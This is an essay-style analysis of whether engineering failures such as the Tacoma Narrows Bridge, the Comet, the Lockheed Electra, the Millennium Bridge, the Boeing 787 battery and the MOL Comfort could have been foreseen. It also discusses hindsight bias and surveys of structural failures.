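| Physics known elsewhere | Flutter in aircraft, wind damage to old bridges | Notch tests, cracked bridges in Belgium | Fatigue in axles and wings |
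| A fact the team thought it had covered | The deck's vertical motion | Sharp hatch corners | The overload of the test section |
| A doubt that others set aside | The narrow deck | No clear example | No clear example |

### Bridges that wind had already wrecked

WSDOT's *1940 Narrows Bridge* counts ten suspension bridges, seven in Europe and three in the United States, that collapsed or were seriously damaged in windstorms between 1818 and 1889. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) names three bridges that failed, the Wheeling Bridge over the Ohio River and two on the Niagara River, and adds that the literature of the day documented these failures well.

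Some earlier collapses looked a lot like Tacoma's. When the Wheeling Bridge fell in 1854, a local newspaper reported that the deck "twisted and writhed". The chain pier at Brighton was a seaside jetty hung from iron chains. Part of it collapsed in a storm in 1836, and an army officer drew the deck twisting. The Open University says the pier fell "for the very same reason" as the Tacoma bridge. The drawing makes this plausible, though nobody measured how the wind acted on the pier.

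At least one designer learned from these failures. John Roebling wrote in the 1850s that the Wheeling Bridge had lacked stability rather than strength, and he later designed the Brooklyn Bridge to be stable in wind. In 1894 the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers set up a board to find the longest practicable span for a suspension bridge. Its instructions included "wind pressure, oscillations and bracing", listing oscillations separately from pressure. Moisseiff's wind calculation in the 1930s did not make that distinction.

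Bridge engineers had lost sight of this. According to WSDOT, the best designers of the 1930s believed that heavy traffic and poor workmanship had caused the earlier failures. In March 1941 James Finch, a civil engineering professor at Columbia University, reviewed more than a century of failures and wrote that the difficulties "had simply been forgotten". *Case histories and the study of structural failures* argues that engineers pay least attention to old failures during long periods of rapid technical progress, and gives bridge building from the 1840s to the 1930s as an example.

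Ammann and colleagues wrote in their 1941 report that wind had been disastrous for "much lighter and shorter" suspension bridges, but that engineers had not realised it would affect one as large as Tacoma. On this account, engineers had not entirely forgotten the earlier failures, but thought that size protected them. This was partly reasonable, because the big bridges built after 1883 were also heavy, and they stood. But the Tacoma bridge was big only in length, and its deck was light per foot of span and had very little stiffness, like the decks of the wrecked bridges.

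Designers made large bridges much shallower relative to their spans during the 1930s. By WSDOT's figures, the ratio of span to girder depth was 120 on the George Washington Bridge, 209 on the Bronx-Whitestone and 350 at Tacoma. The Bronx-Whitestone was the nearest precedent for a shallow plate girder, but its span was only 31 times its width, compared with 72 at Tacoma. It was evidence that a shallow deck could bounce and survive, but a poor guide to the behavior of a deck that was also very narrow.

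### What aircraft engineers knew about flutter

In 1916, British engineers traced violent vibrations in a bomber's tail to flutter. In 1934 Theodore Theodorsen, of the US government's aeronautical research agency, worked out a theory of flutter from first principles, according to Perry, a NASA engineer who has recalculated its results. In *General Theory of Aerodynamic Instability and the Mechanism of Flutter*, Theodorsen calculated the forces that air exerts on an oscillating wing and used them to analyse when the motion becomes unstable. The theory covered a wing that could move in three independent ways, including movement of its aileron, the hinged control surface. A later report, *Mechanism of Flutter*, describes many wind tunnel experiments on wings that checked the theory.

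A bridge designer who had read all this in 1938 could not have calculated the critical wind speed at Tacoma. The theory assumes that air flows smoothly over a wing and leaves cleanly at its sharp rear edge, so it does not fit a blunt bridge deck. Scanlan made the same point about Bleich's 1948 analysis.

Even the best aerodynamicists were unsure what had happened. *Still Twisting* (Petroski, 1991) recounts that Theodore von Kármán at first blamed the regular shedding of vortices. But the 1941 report he signed called resonance with these vortices "very improbable" as an important cause and blamed turbulence instead. By Petroski's account, research that Scanlan took part in from about 1971 eventually explained the mechanism. So nobody in 1938 understood the detailed physics of a blunt, twisting deck.

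But engineers could borrow the aircraft industry's methods without its equations. They could put a model in a wind tunnel and raise the wind speed until the model started to twist, which would give them the critical speed even if they couldn't explain the twisting. Burt Farquharson, who had worked at Boeing for two years, did much the same for the Tacoma bridge. According to WSDOT's *People of the 1940 Narrows Bridge*, he started from basic information that aircraft designers had developed in the late 1930s. The model tests showed the danger of twisting within months, but they started too late to save the bridge. A similar test was scientifically possible in 1938.

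### The reviewers' doubts about a narrow deck

Two sets of reviewers noticed before construction that the Tacoma design was unusually narrow. Three engineers examined it for Lacey Murrow, the state highway director, and reported on 31 August 1938. They had not had time to check the stresses in the cables and girders, but they had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff", according to Griggs. They acknowledged that a span 72 times its width was unprecedented but said it "should give no concern".

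The engineers gave reasons for thinking that the designer could lengthen the Tacoma span without widening it. They said the deflection theory had proved that stress did not limit how narrow a bridge could be, and that the only limit was how far the deck could swing sideways before drivers became uncomfortable or afraid. They relied on the bridge's own weight to hold the cables steady, and at Tacoma that weight made up about six-sevenths of the total load in the cables. They also pointed out that the George Washington Bridge had no stiffening truss.

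Finding the gap in this reasoning takes no knowledge of flutter. The six-sevenths figure compares the weight of the bridge with the weight of its traffic. A light bridge with two lanes can have the same ratio as a heavy bridge with eight, yet face the same wind. The comparison with the George Washington Bridge, which relied on its great weight, had the same flaw.

T. L. Condron was more cautious. The News Tribune (1940), a Tacoma newspaper, identified Condron as the consulting engineer for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the federal agency that lent most of the money. Condron wrote that he did not "pretend to be qualified" to check the design of a long suspension bridge. His only technical reservation was the bridge's unusual narrowness, and he thought the design was probably sound even so. He said a wider bridge would be better for several reasons, and recommended that the authority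 seriously consider widening it before awarding the contract, if the increase in cost was reasonable.

Condron asked for a wider deck to be seriously considered, but he did not make it a condition of the loan. The state adopted Moisseiff's design at the original width, and Condron accepted it. Griggs thinks that Condron and the three engineers gave Moisseiff the benefit of the doubt because of his reputation, although this was Moisseiff's first suspension bridge as chief structural engineer. Another reason not to widen the bridge was that the forecast traffic did not justify more than two lanes. The forecast proved wrong. According to WSDOT's *Aftermath*, revenues in the first four months would have justified a four-lane bridge costing $10 million.

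A wider deck might not have saved the bridge. Widening it from 39 to 60 feet, to match the Golden Gate's ratio of span to width, would have raised the critical wind speed from about 40 mph to about 60 if the twisting frequency had stayed the same. The bridge would then have survived 7 November but might have fallen in a stronger storm. Clark Eldridge's original design was also only 39 feet wide, with a span of 2,600 feet, so Condron could have raised almost the same objection to it. Its 25-foot trusses were the more important difference. Condron had noticed one of the features that made the bridge dangerous, but nothing in the letter that Griggs quotes concerns twisting or any vertical motion of the deck.

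WSDOT reports that Eldridge and other state engineers also protested against the solid girders, which Eldridge called "sails". David Glenn, the field engineer for the Public Works Administration, the agency that gave the grant, warned of faults in the design and refused to recommend acceptance of the finished bridge, but the agency and the state accepted it anyway. Newspapers reported this in January 1941, and the agency dismissed Glenn two weeks later. According to the News Tribune, the toll authority's chief engineer claimed that Moisseiff had known before the opening that the bridge swung, but had assured the engineers that this would be simple to correct.

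### Cold steel before the Liberty ships

Knowledge of brittle steel was more scattered. The French engineer Georges Charpy had described the pendulum test for notched bars in 1901, and other engineers had already used similar tests. By the 1930s metallurgists knew that many ordinary steels absorbed much less energy in such a test when cold.

Earlier failures of welded bridges were more public. In March 1938 a welded road bridge over the Albert Canal at Hasselt, Belgium, cracked loudly and fell into the water a few minutes later, though it was little more than a year old and lightly loaded. It was a Vierendeel truss, a frame with upright posts but no diagonals, so its joints had to resist severe bending. Two other Belgian bridges of the same type cracked in very cold weather in January 1940, though neither fell. About three years before the *Schenectady* broke at its dock, a shipbuilder who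 studied these cases would have seen welded steel breaking suddenly, in the cold, at joints that concentrated stress.

It was not obvious what a shipbuilder should conclude, though, because engineers disagreed about how far to blame the steel, the stress left by welding or the shape of the joints. Those who blamed the joints could reasonably think that the bridge failures were not relevant to a ship's hull, which has no Vierendeel joints. And since the classification societies believed they had enough experience of welded hulls, they had no strong reason to look at bridges.

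Engineers could also use the notch test only to rank steels, not to determine how much energy a plate needed to absorb to be safe in a hull. Williams and Ellinger could relate the test to ships only because they had plates from dozens that had broken. Alan Griffith, a researcher at the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, had worked out in 1920 how long a crack has to be before it will run through glass. Steel is harder to analyze because the metal at the tip of a crack stretches and absorbs far more energy than Griffith's formula allows for. Engineers did not extend the theory to metals until about 1950.

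For the ships, then, the danger was known from existing physics, but not its size. The National Bureau of Standards warned the Coast Guard about notches and cold only about four months after the *Schenectady* broke, which suggests the government could have had the same advice earlier if it had asked.

### Fatigue before the Comet

Fatigue was the best understood of the three mechanisms. A broken locomotive axle caused a railway disaster near Versailles in 1842 that killed more than 50 people, and engineers began to study why axles that had run safely for years suddenly snapped. In the 1850s and 1860s the Prussian railway engineer August Wöhler rotated axles under load until they broke. He found that they could fail at stresses far below their ordinary strength if the load was repeated often enough, and that the range of stress mattered more than its maximum.

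Aircraft designers had more recent examples. A Stinson airliner lost a wing to fatigue in Australia in 1945, killing all ten people on board. In 1948 a Martin 2-0-2 crashed in Minnesota with 37 people aboard after a fatigue crack in a wing fitting. A de Havilland Dove, a small airliner, crashed in Western Australia in 1951 because fatigue had cracked its wing spar. De Havilland therefore had direct experience of fatigue before the Comet entered service.

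These crashes may have misled engineers about the Comet, because they all involved wings and seemed to confirm that gusts were the main danger. Wöhler's results did not rule out fatigue in the cabin, since a high enough stress can break a part after a few thousand cycles. But an engineer who focused on recent accidents had good reason to test the wings first.

Fatigue was even the subject of a popular novel, Nevil Shute's *No Highway* (1948), in which an engineer predicts that the tail of a new airliner will break off from fatigue after about 1,400 hours in the air, and hardly anyone believes him. Shute had once worked for de Havilland. University of Houston's *The Comet Failures* (2003) notes that the book appeared while the company was still designing the Comet, and repeats the historian Henry Petroski's explanation that Shute had simply followed sound engineering instincts.

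This is probably right, and it makes the novel less remarkable. Shute wrote about a tailplane, not a pressurised cabin. His figure of 1,400 is in hours, so it can't be compared directly with the 1,290 flights of the Comet lost off Elba, which usually lasted more than an hour each. The book also seems prophetic partly because Shute's airliner is called the Reindeer, and Comet is one of Santa's reindeer. Still, if a novelist could build a plot around fatigue in an airliner, the general danger cannot have been obscure.

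The Comet is mainly a case where the team knew the relevant fact and thought they had accounted for it, since Robert Harper had been aware of what the early overload might do to the test section. The evidence is mixed on whether the company could have known how little margin it had. Nobody could accurately calculate the benefit of the overload, but strain gauges had existed since the late 1930s, so an engineer could have measured the stress at the window corners before the aircraft carried passengers.

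### How far does hindsight mislead?

Almost any failure looks foreseeable once an inquiry has collected the documents. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this tendency in experiments published in 1975. Participants read short accounts of events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some were first told that one of the outcomes had occurred. They gave that outcome a higher probability than participants who had been told nothing, even when it was not the real outcome.

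Most participants did not notice that knowing the outcome had affected their judgment. Fischhoff asked some to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and others to predict what people without that knowledge would say. Both groups still overestimated how predictable the outcome had been. So a modern reader cannot correct for hindsight just by trying to ignore the outcome.

Eldridge blamed the designers as soon as the Tacoma bridge fell, but Griggs quotes a newspaper article from before the collapse in which Eldridge explained the bouncing and said there was "nothing dangerous about the performance". Eldridge reasoned that the centre span could already rise and fall by 10 feet or more as the temperature changed, so a four-foot bounce would not strain it. Eldridge knew the structure as well as anyone and had opposed its girders, yet apparently did not expect them to destroy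 it.

Some warnings are also exaggerated in retelling. A much later article in the Peninsula Daily News says that the bridge designer Dexter Smith told an engineering conference in the spring of 1940 that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would collapse in winds of 40 mph, and that the audience shouted at him to get out. The state did later choose Smith to lead the design of the replacement. But no other account of the case includes this story, and the speed is suspiciously close to the wind speed when the bridge collapsed. Farquharson's team did not find the danger of twisting until that autumn, so it is hard to see how Smith could have known the figure. It would be unwise to rely on the story without a copy of his conference paper.

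Doubts about successful structures also leave little trace. Suppose that one in 100 designs beyond precedent has a hidden flaw, and that reviewers question 80 per cent of the flawed designs and 20 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they would question 8 of the 10 flawed ones and 198 of the 990 sound ones, so only about one doubt in 26 would prove right. These percentages are invented, and nobody has the records to replace them with real ones, because inquiries rarely collect letters about bridges that stay up. An official who set aside letters like Condron's might have been right most of the time.

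Some of the evidence is still useful despite hindsight, however, because it predates the Tacoma collapse. This includes the Army's 1894 instruction, Theodorsen's theory, the reports of the Wheeling collapse, and Condron's letter, written two years before Tacoma. The fair question is whether an engineer who knew only these things would have had reason to investigate, which is a much lower standard than predicting the failure.

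### What better reading would have solved

By that standard, reading would have helped most at Tacoma. The record of earlier failures was public, and it showed that wind could make a light, flexible deck heave and twist until it broke. An engineer who took this seriously did not need a theory of flutter to make the deck heavier and stiffer than traffic required, as Roebling had done, or to test a model. The 1941 board said that engineers already had enough knowledge and experience to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and that further research would mainly make such bridges cheaper.

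Reading earlier work would have helped the shipbuilders somewhat less. The Belgian failures and the notch tests gave them grounds to round off hatch corners, keep a few riveted joints and test plate samples in the cold. They would not have learned how tough the steel had to be, and a strict toughness requirement might have slowed production while the Allies were losing ships to submarines.

It would have helped de Havilland least, because its engineers already knew about fatigue and what might be wrong with their test. They needed a second specimen and a measurement of the stress at the window corners, and they could not have got either from published work.

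In every case engineers needed an experiment to find the missing number, whether it was the wind speed at which the deck would start to twist, the toughness that a hull needed, or the life of a cabin that nobody had overloaded. But they had to suspect the mechanism before they would look for the number, and at Tacoma the people most likely to suspect it were in another profession. The federal government asked an aerodynamicist, von Kármán, to examine the bridge only after it had fallen.

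## Have computer simulation and modern certification ended such surprises?

Computer simulation and modern certification have not ended such surprises, although both help reviewers avoid some kinds of mistake. Two Lockheed Electra airliners broke up in flight, one in 1959 and one in 1960. London's Millennium Bridge swayed under its first crowds in 2000. In 2013 batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s, and the container ship *MOL Comfort* broke in half at sea. Reviewers had approved all four designs, and some engineers had already described the physical process behind each problem.

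### Wrong models and missing mechanisms

A review can miss a flaw because the reviewers know the structure could fail in a certain way but use a model that gives the wrong answer. It can also miss one because nobody considers that failure mechanism, so nobody does the calculation.

In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank during a ballasting trial because a computer model with too coarse a grid had underestimated the shear stress in some walls by almost half. Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly counter a faulty automatic command to push the nose down, but two crews could not. Their planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

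Computers mainly improve the models. A finite-element program divides a structure into thousands of small pieces and calculates the stress in each. With a fine enough grid, it would have shown de Havilland the peak stress at the Comet's window corners. But a program simulates only the loads and movements that engineers put into it. Even a perfect simulation of the Tacoma deck under a steady sideways wind load would have wrongly indicated that the bridge was safe.

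The distinction is not always sharp, because a model can include the right mechanism but leave out a load that helps to cause it.

### The Lockheed Electra

The Electra was the first large American airliner with turboprop engines, in which a gas turbine drives a propeller. When Lockheed applied for approval in 1955, the rules did not cover the special features of turbine aircraft, so the US regulator, then the Civil Aeronautics Administration, wrote extra conditions for the Electra. The agency had too few staff to check everything itself, so it approved the basic data and methods and authorised Lockheed employees to approve much of the detailed analysis. It certified the aircraft in August 1958.

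Several early problems involved the outer part of the wing. Engineers had measured vibration only in the inboard propellers, because experience suggested that those were the critical ones. When Lockheed introduced a different make of propeller, engineers also measured an outboard one and found its stress higher than the inboard one's and above the acceptable level. The wing twisted more than expected at higher speeds, so air met the outboard propellers at a steeper angle. In a dive test after the first deliveries, turbulence buckled the wing near an outboard engine. Lockheed tilted the engines and reinforced the wing, and the aircraft stayed in service.

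A Lockheed Electra lost its left wing over Texas on 29 September 1959, killing all 34 people on board, according to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Braniff Airways, Inc., Lockheed Electra, N 9705C, Buffalo, Texas* (1961). Another lost its right wing over Indiana on 17 March 1960, killing 63. The Board's *Northwest Airlines Lockheed Electra, N 121US, near Cannelton, Indiana* (1961) concluded that swinging engines had set off flutter in the wing.

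The motion, called whirl flutter, depends on the propeller acting as a gyroscope. If an engine on a springy mount tips up or down while its propeller is still, it bobs. If the propeller is spinning, the engine also swings sideways, so the hub moves in a circle or oval. This changes the angle at which the blades meet the air and produces new forces on the propeller. Below a critical air speed the motion dies out, but above it the hub spirals outwards until something breaks or the mount stops it from moving further.

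*Propeller-Rotor Whirl Flutter*, a NASA review by Reed, reports that Taylor and Browne found this instability by calculation in 1938. Engineers treated it as a practical problem only after what Reed calls its "rediscovery" in 1960. The critical speed depends on the stiffness and damping of the mount and on the distance from the propeller to the point about which the engine pivots. Surprisingly, in idealised models, an engine mounted with equal stiffness up-and-down and sideways is more prone to whirl flutter than one mounted with much less stiffness in one of those directions.

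According to Reed, an undamaged Electra had an adequate margin against whirl flutter. A reviewer who knew the 1938 theory and checked the aircraft as built would therefore have passed it. The danger came from engine mounts that pilots were damaging without knowing it.

FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra* explains how landings could damage the engine mounts. Pilots used to land older airliners by cutting the power well above the runway and gliding down. When they did this in an Electra, the big propellers produced a lot of drag, and the wing lost lift because the propellers were no longer blowing air over it. The aircraft dropped hard, and some landings broke the upper engine mount. Ground crews could not see the damage on an ordinary walk-round because four other mounts still held the engine level. With the upper mount broken, the engine wobbled at a rate closer to the wing's natural frequency,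 so its motion could make the wing vibrate.

Engineers from Lockheed and NASA reproduced this in a wind tunnel with a one-eighth scale model. When they made its outboard engine mounts less stiff, the propellers' whirl combined with the flapping of the wing and became unstable. The wreckage of the second aircraft also fits this explanation. Scratches shaped like partial ellipses on an engine showed that it had swung repeatedly relative to the wing.

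The evidence about what loosened the mounts of these two aircraft is weaker. The Civil Aeronautics Board could not show that any of the damage to the Indiana aircraft's mounts existed before its last flight. Some passengers on the previous leg said the landing at Chicago was very hard, but others called it normal.

After the second crash, the FAA, which had by then replaced the old regulator, limited the Electra's speed instead of grounding it. Within five days of the first limit, it had cut the maximum cruising speed from 324 knots to 225. This was a sensible response to flutter, which depends on air speed, though it would not have helped a cabin with fatigue cracks. Lockheed strengthened the mounts, engine housings and wings, and finished work on the last aircraft on 5 July 1961, according to Wikiwand's *Lockheed Electra Action Program*.

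The re-examination also found that the designers had left out significant loads on some of the wing's ribs and had wrongly estimated how the outboard engines would respond to turbulence. In 1964 a new rule required manufacturers to consider whirl flutter, including when part of an engine mount has failed.

### The Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge is a footbridge over the Thames, designed with the engineering firm Arup. Its cables are unusually flat for a suspension bridge, dipping only about 2.3 metres over a main span of 144 metres. An estimated 80,000 people crossed on the opening day, 10 June 2000, with up to 2,000 on the bridge at once. The deck swayed from side to side so much that some people held on to the railings, and the authorities closed the bridge two days later.

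The designers had checked the bridge for the up-and-down force of footsteps, as the British standard required. But walking also pushes a deck sideways, to the left with one foot and to the right with the other. People usually take about two steps a second, so the sideways push repeats about once a second. The standard had no requirement for this force, which is small when the ground is still.

Arup investigated by having groups walk steadily over each span, at a pace that matched the span's natural frequency, while instruments recorded its movement. *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes how engineers used the resulting steady movement to calculate the force the crowd was supplying.

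They found that the sideways force increased with the speed of the deck. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, expressed this as:

F = kv

F is the part of one walker's sideways force that is in step with the deck's motion, v is the deck's sideways speed at the walker's position, and k is about 300 newtons for each metre per second. If the deck is moving sideways at 0.1 metres per second, each person pushes it in the direction it is already moving with about 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3 kg bag.

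This is the same kind of feedback as at Tacoma, with people in place of wind. For a span that sways most in the middle and not at all at its ends, N people spread evenly along it have half the effect of N people at the centre. The crowd's push is therefore Nkv/2, where v is now the speed at the centre. The damping force is 4πζfMv, where ζ is the damping as a fraction of the critical value (the amount that would just stop the deck from oscillating), f is the natural frequency and M is the effective moving mass. Setting the two equal gives the critical number of people:

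N = 8πζfM/k

The speed cancels out, so the threshold is a number of people, not an amount of movement. If the sway doubles, the walkers put in four times as much energy, but damping also removes four times as much. A disturbance dies away with fewer than N people and grows with more.

Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* explains that the movement seemed to switch on and off because there is no sign of the problem until the crowd reaches a critical number. A trial with a smaller crowd would therefore have reassured the engineers without revealing the problem. A later test found that as few as about 160 people were enough to cause the movement.

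The formula also implies a remedy, since doubling the damping doubles the crowd that the bridge can carry. *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (Bridge Design & Engineering, 2000) puts the measured damping at only about 1 per cent of critical. Engineers fitted 91 dampers, at a cost of about $8.9 million, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

Scientists still disagree about why k is positive. Arup's first explanation was that people fall into step with a moving deck. In 2005 the mathematician Steven Strogatz and colleagues turned this into a model in which a few people happen to walk in time, the deck starts to move and the movement makes others join them. In the model, the synchronised walking and the swaying appear together above a critical number of people, again about 160.

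Igor Belykh and colleagues disputed this in a 2021 paper in *Nature Communications*, arguing that synchronised steps result from the instability rather than cause it. A person on a swaying deck adjusts where each foot lands to stay upright, and on average these adjustments push the deck in the direction it is moving, even if everyone walks at a different pace. They simulated three models of walking, including one in which people readily fell into step, and in all three this average push started the movement.

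The bridge's frequencies support Belykh and colleagues' explanation. The main span swayed at 0.49 cycles a second and the south span at 0.77, while only the north span, at 1.05, was close to the frequency of normal walking. To match the main span, people would have had to walk at half their usual pace. Synchronised walking probably happened once the deck was moving strongly, since many witnesses saw it, but it does not explain very well why the main span began to sway.

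If walkers have to fall into step to make a bridge sway, a bridge with a natural frequency well away from one cycle a second is fairly safe. If they do not, engineers have to check a much wider range of frequencies.

A crowd of demonstrators made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975, and in 1993 Yozo Fujino and colleagues described the same problem on a crowded footbridge in Japan, though they published in a journal of earthquake engineering. Roger Ridsdill Smith, a structural engineer at Arup, therefore overstated the case when he said soon after the opening that "nobody could have foreseen the problems", as reported in Building's *Not with a bang but a wobble*. Auckland's is a large road bridge, so the problem did not depend on flat cables, the most obvious novelty of the London design. Any bridge with a low sideways frequency, little damping and enough people on it can sway like this.

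### The Boeing 787 battery

Regulators considered the risk of battery overheating when they reviewed the 787. Boeing told the FAA in 2004 that the aircraft would use lithium-ion batteries, which no large airliner then had as permanent, rechargeable equipment. The FAA decided that its existing battery rules were not suited to them. It warned in 2006 that such batteries were much more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself uncontrollably. In 2007 it issued nine special conditions, one of which required a design that would rule out self-sustaining rises in temperature or pressure.

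*Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines what Boeing and the FAA did next. Boeing classed a battery fire as catastrophic, meaning it should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. It classed smoke without fire as hazardous, with a limit of once in 10 million. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, so its engineers designed strong protection against overcharging. They expected a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells to make that cell vent smoke without affecting the others.

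This belief rested mainly on one test. In November 2006 GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery, drove a steel nail into a fully charged cell to cause a short circuit. Smoke came out, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. GS Yuasa ran the test at a normal temperature for the compartment, not at the battery's 158°F (70°C) limit. As with the Comet, the test article also differed from the product in important ways, because it was an early version of the battery and its case was not electrically grounded as it would be in the aircraft.

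After the failures, researchers repeated the test. The runaway spread from one cell to all the others at 158°F without a ground connection, but did not spread at about 55°F (13°C) with one. Japan's accident investigators ran three more tests, and it spread in the two that used a grounded battery connected to its charger. A single trial could not have shown how much the result depended on the conditions.

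Boeing also estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. GS Yuasa had made some 14,000 industrial cells of similar construction, and none had failed. The 787 fleet had two ventings in its first 52,000 hours. At the estimated rate, the expected number in that time was about 0.005 and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

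The sample of 14,000 industrial cells may have been large enough, but only if cells in an aircraft are used in similar ways and conditions to cells in a factory. If a product has had no failures, its failure rate is probably below three divided by its total hours of use. Each 787 has 16 such cells in two batteries, so supporting a rate of one venting in 10 million flight hours would have required about 480 million hours of industrial cell use without a failure. The 14,000 cells would reach that total in about four years. However, the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing how the industrial and aircraft cells were used or their environments. A 787 battery goes through pressure changes on every flight and supplies very large currents when it starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail.

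There had been warnings during development. A battery caught fire at a supplier in November 2006, and a cell vented in a laboratory in July 2009. The companies redesigned the battery after each event, mainly to prevent improper charging and discharging. The FAA knew of both events but did not require a thermal runaway test. It had not audited GS Yuasa either, because it regarded the battery as a backup system, not a critical part.

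On 7 January 2013 cleaners smelled smoke on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, about 20 minutes after landing. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its main battery failed. Nobody died, and one firefighter had minor injuries. The FAA grounded 787s in the United States that day, and other countries did the same. The groundings lasted until Boeing had a new battery design in April.

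The new battery has more insulation between its cells and sits in a sealed steel enclosure with a pipe that carries any smoke out of the aircraft. This was a good choice because nobody was sure what had started the short circuits. The NTSB found that the factory's process could leave metal debris and wrinkles in the cells, and that its inspections could not reliably detect them. FlightGlobal reported that Japan's safety board could not pinpoint the cause of the second failure but thought the cold might have contributed.

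In January 2014 a technician saw white smoke coming from beneath a third 787, parked at Narita (Japan Civil Aviation Bureau, *Assessment Report*, 2014). A cell had vented again, but this time the damage did not spread through the battery. The redesign had limited the effects of a failure whose cause the engineers still did not fully understand.

### The *MOL Comfort*

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the *MOL Comfort*, a ship that could carry 8,110 twenty-foot containers. ClassNK, the Japanese classification society, confirmed that the ship's plans and hull met international rules and its own. On 17 June 2013 the ship was crossing the Indian Ocean in waves of about 5.5 metres when its bottom cracked near the middle. The 26 crew escaped by lifeboat. The hull broke in two, and both halves later sank in water 3,000 to 4,000 metres deep, along with the ship's records.

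A loaded container ship usually hogs, as the *Schenectady* did, so its bottom is compressed along its length. A steel plate under too much compression buckles, bowing out of shape and losing strength. The rules covered hogging. But water pressure on the bottom and sides also compresses the bottom plates across the ship, and plates compressed in both directions buckle at a lower load. The rules did not explicitly account for this when setting the strength of the hull as a whole.

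The rules did not explicitly account for whipping either. When a wave slams into the bow, the hull vibrates, which adds to the bending from the wave itself. Shipbuilders knew about whipping, but the international rule for wave loads did not specify a wave height or a ship's speed. It was based on past experience of damage, and ships had since become much larger.

According to Seatrade Maritime, the *MOL Comfort* did as well as similar ships under the international standard for bending strength, but much worse when ClassNK's investigators included sideways loads. Reviewers relying on the standard could not have distinguished the weak design from the stronger ones.

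The Japanese government set up a committee, which tried to reproduce the accident by computer. The report of the Committee on Large Container Ship Safety (2015) compares three attempts:

| | Committee, 2013 | ClassNK, 2014 | Committee, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's speed | 17 knots | 17 knots | 15 knots |
| Wave height | 5.5 m | 7.5 m | 8 m |
| Allowance for variation in hull strength | No | Yes | Yes |
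| Could the hull break? | No | Yes | Yes |

The simulated ship broke only when the investigators assumed waves higher than reported and allowed for a hull weaker than average. In the 2015 simulation, the load reached 87 per cent of the hull's average strength, enough to break it only if its strength was near the bottom of the likely range. For three ships of other designs, the load reached 72, 66 and 56 per cent. ClassNK called the overlap between load and strength "very narrow", according to FreightWaves' *ClassNK releases report on MOL Comfort accident*.

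The inquiries therefore showed that the hull could have broken in this way, but did not establish that it did. The ship's sisters provide better evidence. Inspectors found buckles up to about 20 mm high in the bottom plates of several of them, and none in large container ships of different designs. In the committee's simulation, a load of 90 per cent of the average strength left a permanent buckle of about 15 mm, which grew to about 20 mm after nine repetitions. This suggests that ordinary voyages were bringing the sister ships close to their limit, although the committee warned that its method tends to overestimate the height of buckles.

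The *MOL Comfort* had shown the same symptom. Its maintenance records list similar buckles from January 2010 onwards, more than three years before the ship sank, one hold forward of where it later broke. They list no repairs, and the classification society's periodic surveys did not record the buckles. There is no sign that anyone asked what load could have caused them.

The committee included people from ClassNK, Mitsubishi and the ship's operator, so it had an interest in finding the rules at fault. DNV GL, a rival classification society, blamed a "non-robust" design, according to Maritime Cyprus. DNV GL also had an interest in the outcome, but both accounts can be true, because the design had less reserve strength than others and checks under the rules could not reveal this.

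The committee recommended that the rules explicitly include sideways loads and whipping, and that the rule-makers explain what sea conditions the rules assume. In 2015 the International Association of Classification Societies adopted new requirements for container ships that cover both loads.

### The A320 recall of 2025

A known mechanism can also become dangerous after an update to a well-tried design. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots and diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus suspected the computer that converts the pilots' control inputs into commands for the elevators and ailerons. On 28 November it announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt the computer's data, and that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft needed attention. EASA ordered airlines to fix the aircraft before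 their next passenger flights.

Engineers have known since the 1970s that a fast particle from space can flip a stored 1 to a 0, and designers of aircraft computers routinely protect against it. Some space-weather scientists doubted that the Sun was the cause, because it had not been especially active that day, and suggested a cosmic ray from outside the solar system instead. Particles from either source could have the same effect on a memory chip.

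For most of the aircraft, the fix was to reinstall an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. This suggests that the newer version had lost some of the old one's protection, even though the A320 had been in service since 1988 and reviewers had approved the update. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change.

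## How often do approved designs fail in this way?

Approved designs rarely fail through a mechanism the review did not cover. Floods, collisions, neglect and ordinary mistakes cause most structural failures. The risk is higher for designs that go far beyond precedent, but nobody can say how much higher, because engineers investigate the new designs that fail and seldom count the ones that work.

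The Comet, the Tacoma bridge and the *MOL Comfort* are well known because they failed, so they cannot show how common such failures are. A better starting point is the total harm from structural failure, which is small. *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland* (Duckenfield, 2016) quotes a 1999 estimate that falling buildings kill 0.002 people per 100 million hours of exposure, compared with 15 for travel by car or by air. British statistics from 1974 show an average of six deaths a year from the failure of completed structures. These figures are old, but they cover all causes, so unforeseen mechanisms can account for only some of the deaths.

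### What surveys of failures found

The best-known survey comes from Zurich, where Matousek and Schneider (1976), in *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, examined about 800 failures, using the files of insurance companies. Where engineers were at fault, they sorted the errors by type:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Insufficient knowledge | 36% |
| Underestimating an influence | 16% |
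| Ignorance, carelessness or negligence | 14% |
| Forgetfulness or a slip | 13% |
| Relying on others without enough checking | 9% |
| A situation unknown to anyone at the time | 7% |
| Other | 5% |

On these figures, about one engineering error in 14 involved something nobody could have known. Matousek and Schneider concluded that effective checking could have prevented many of the failures.

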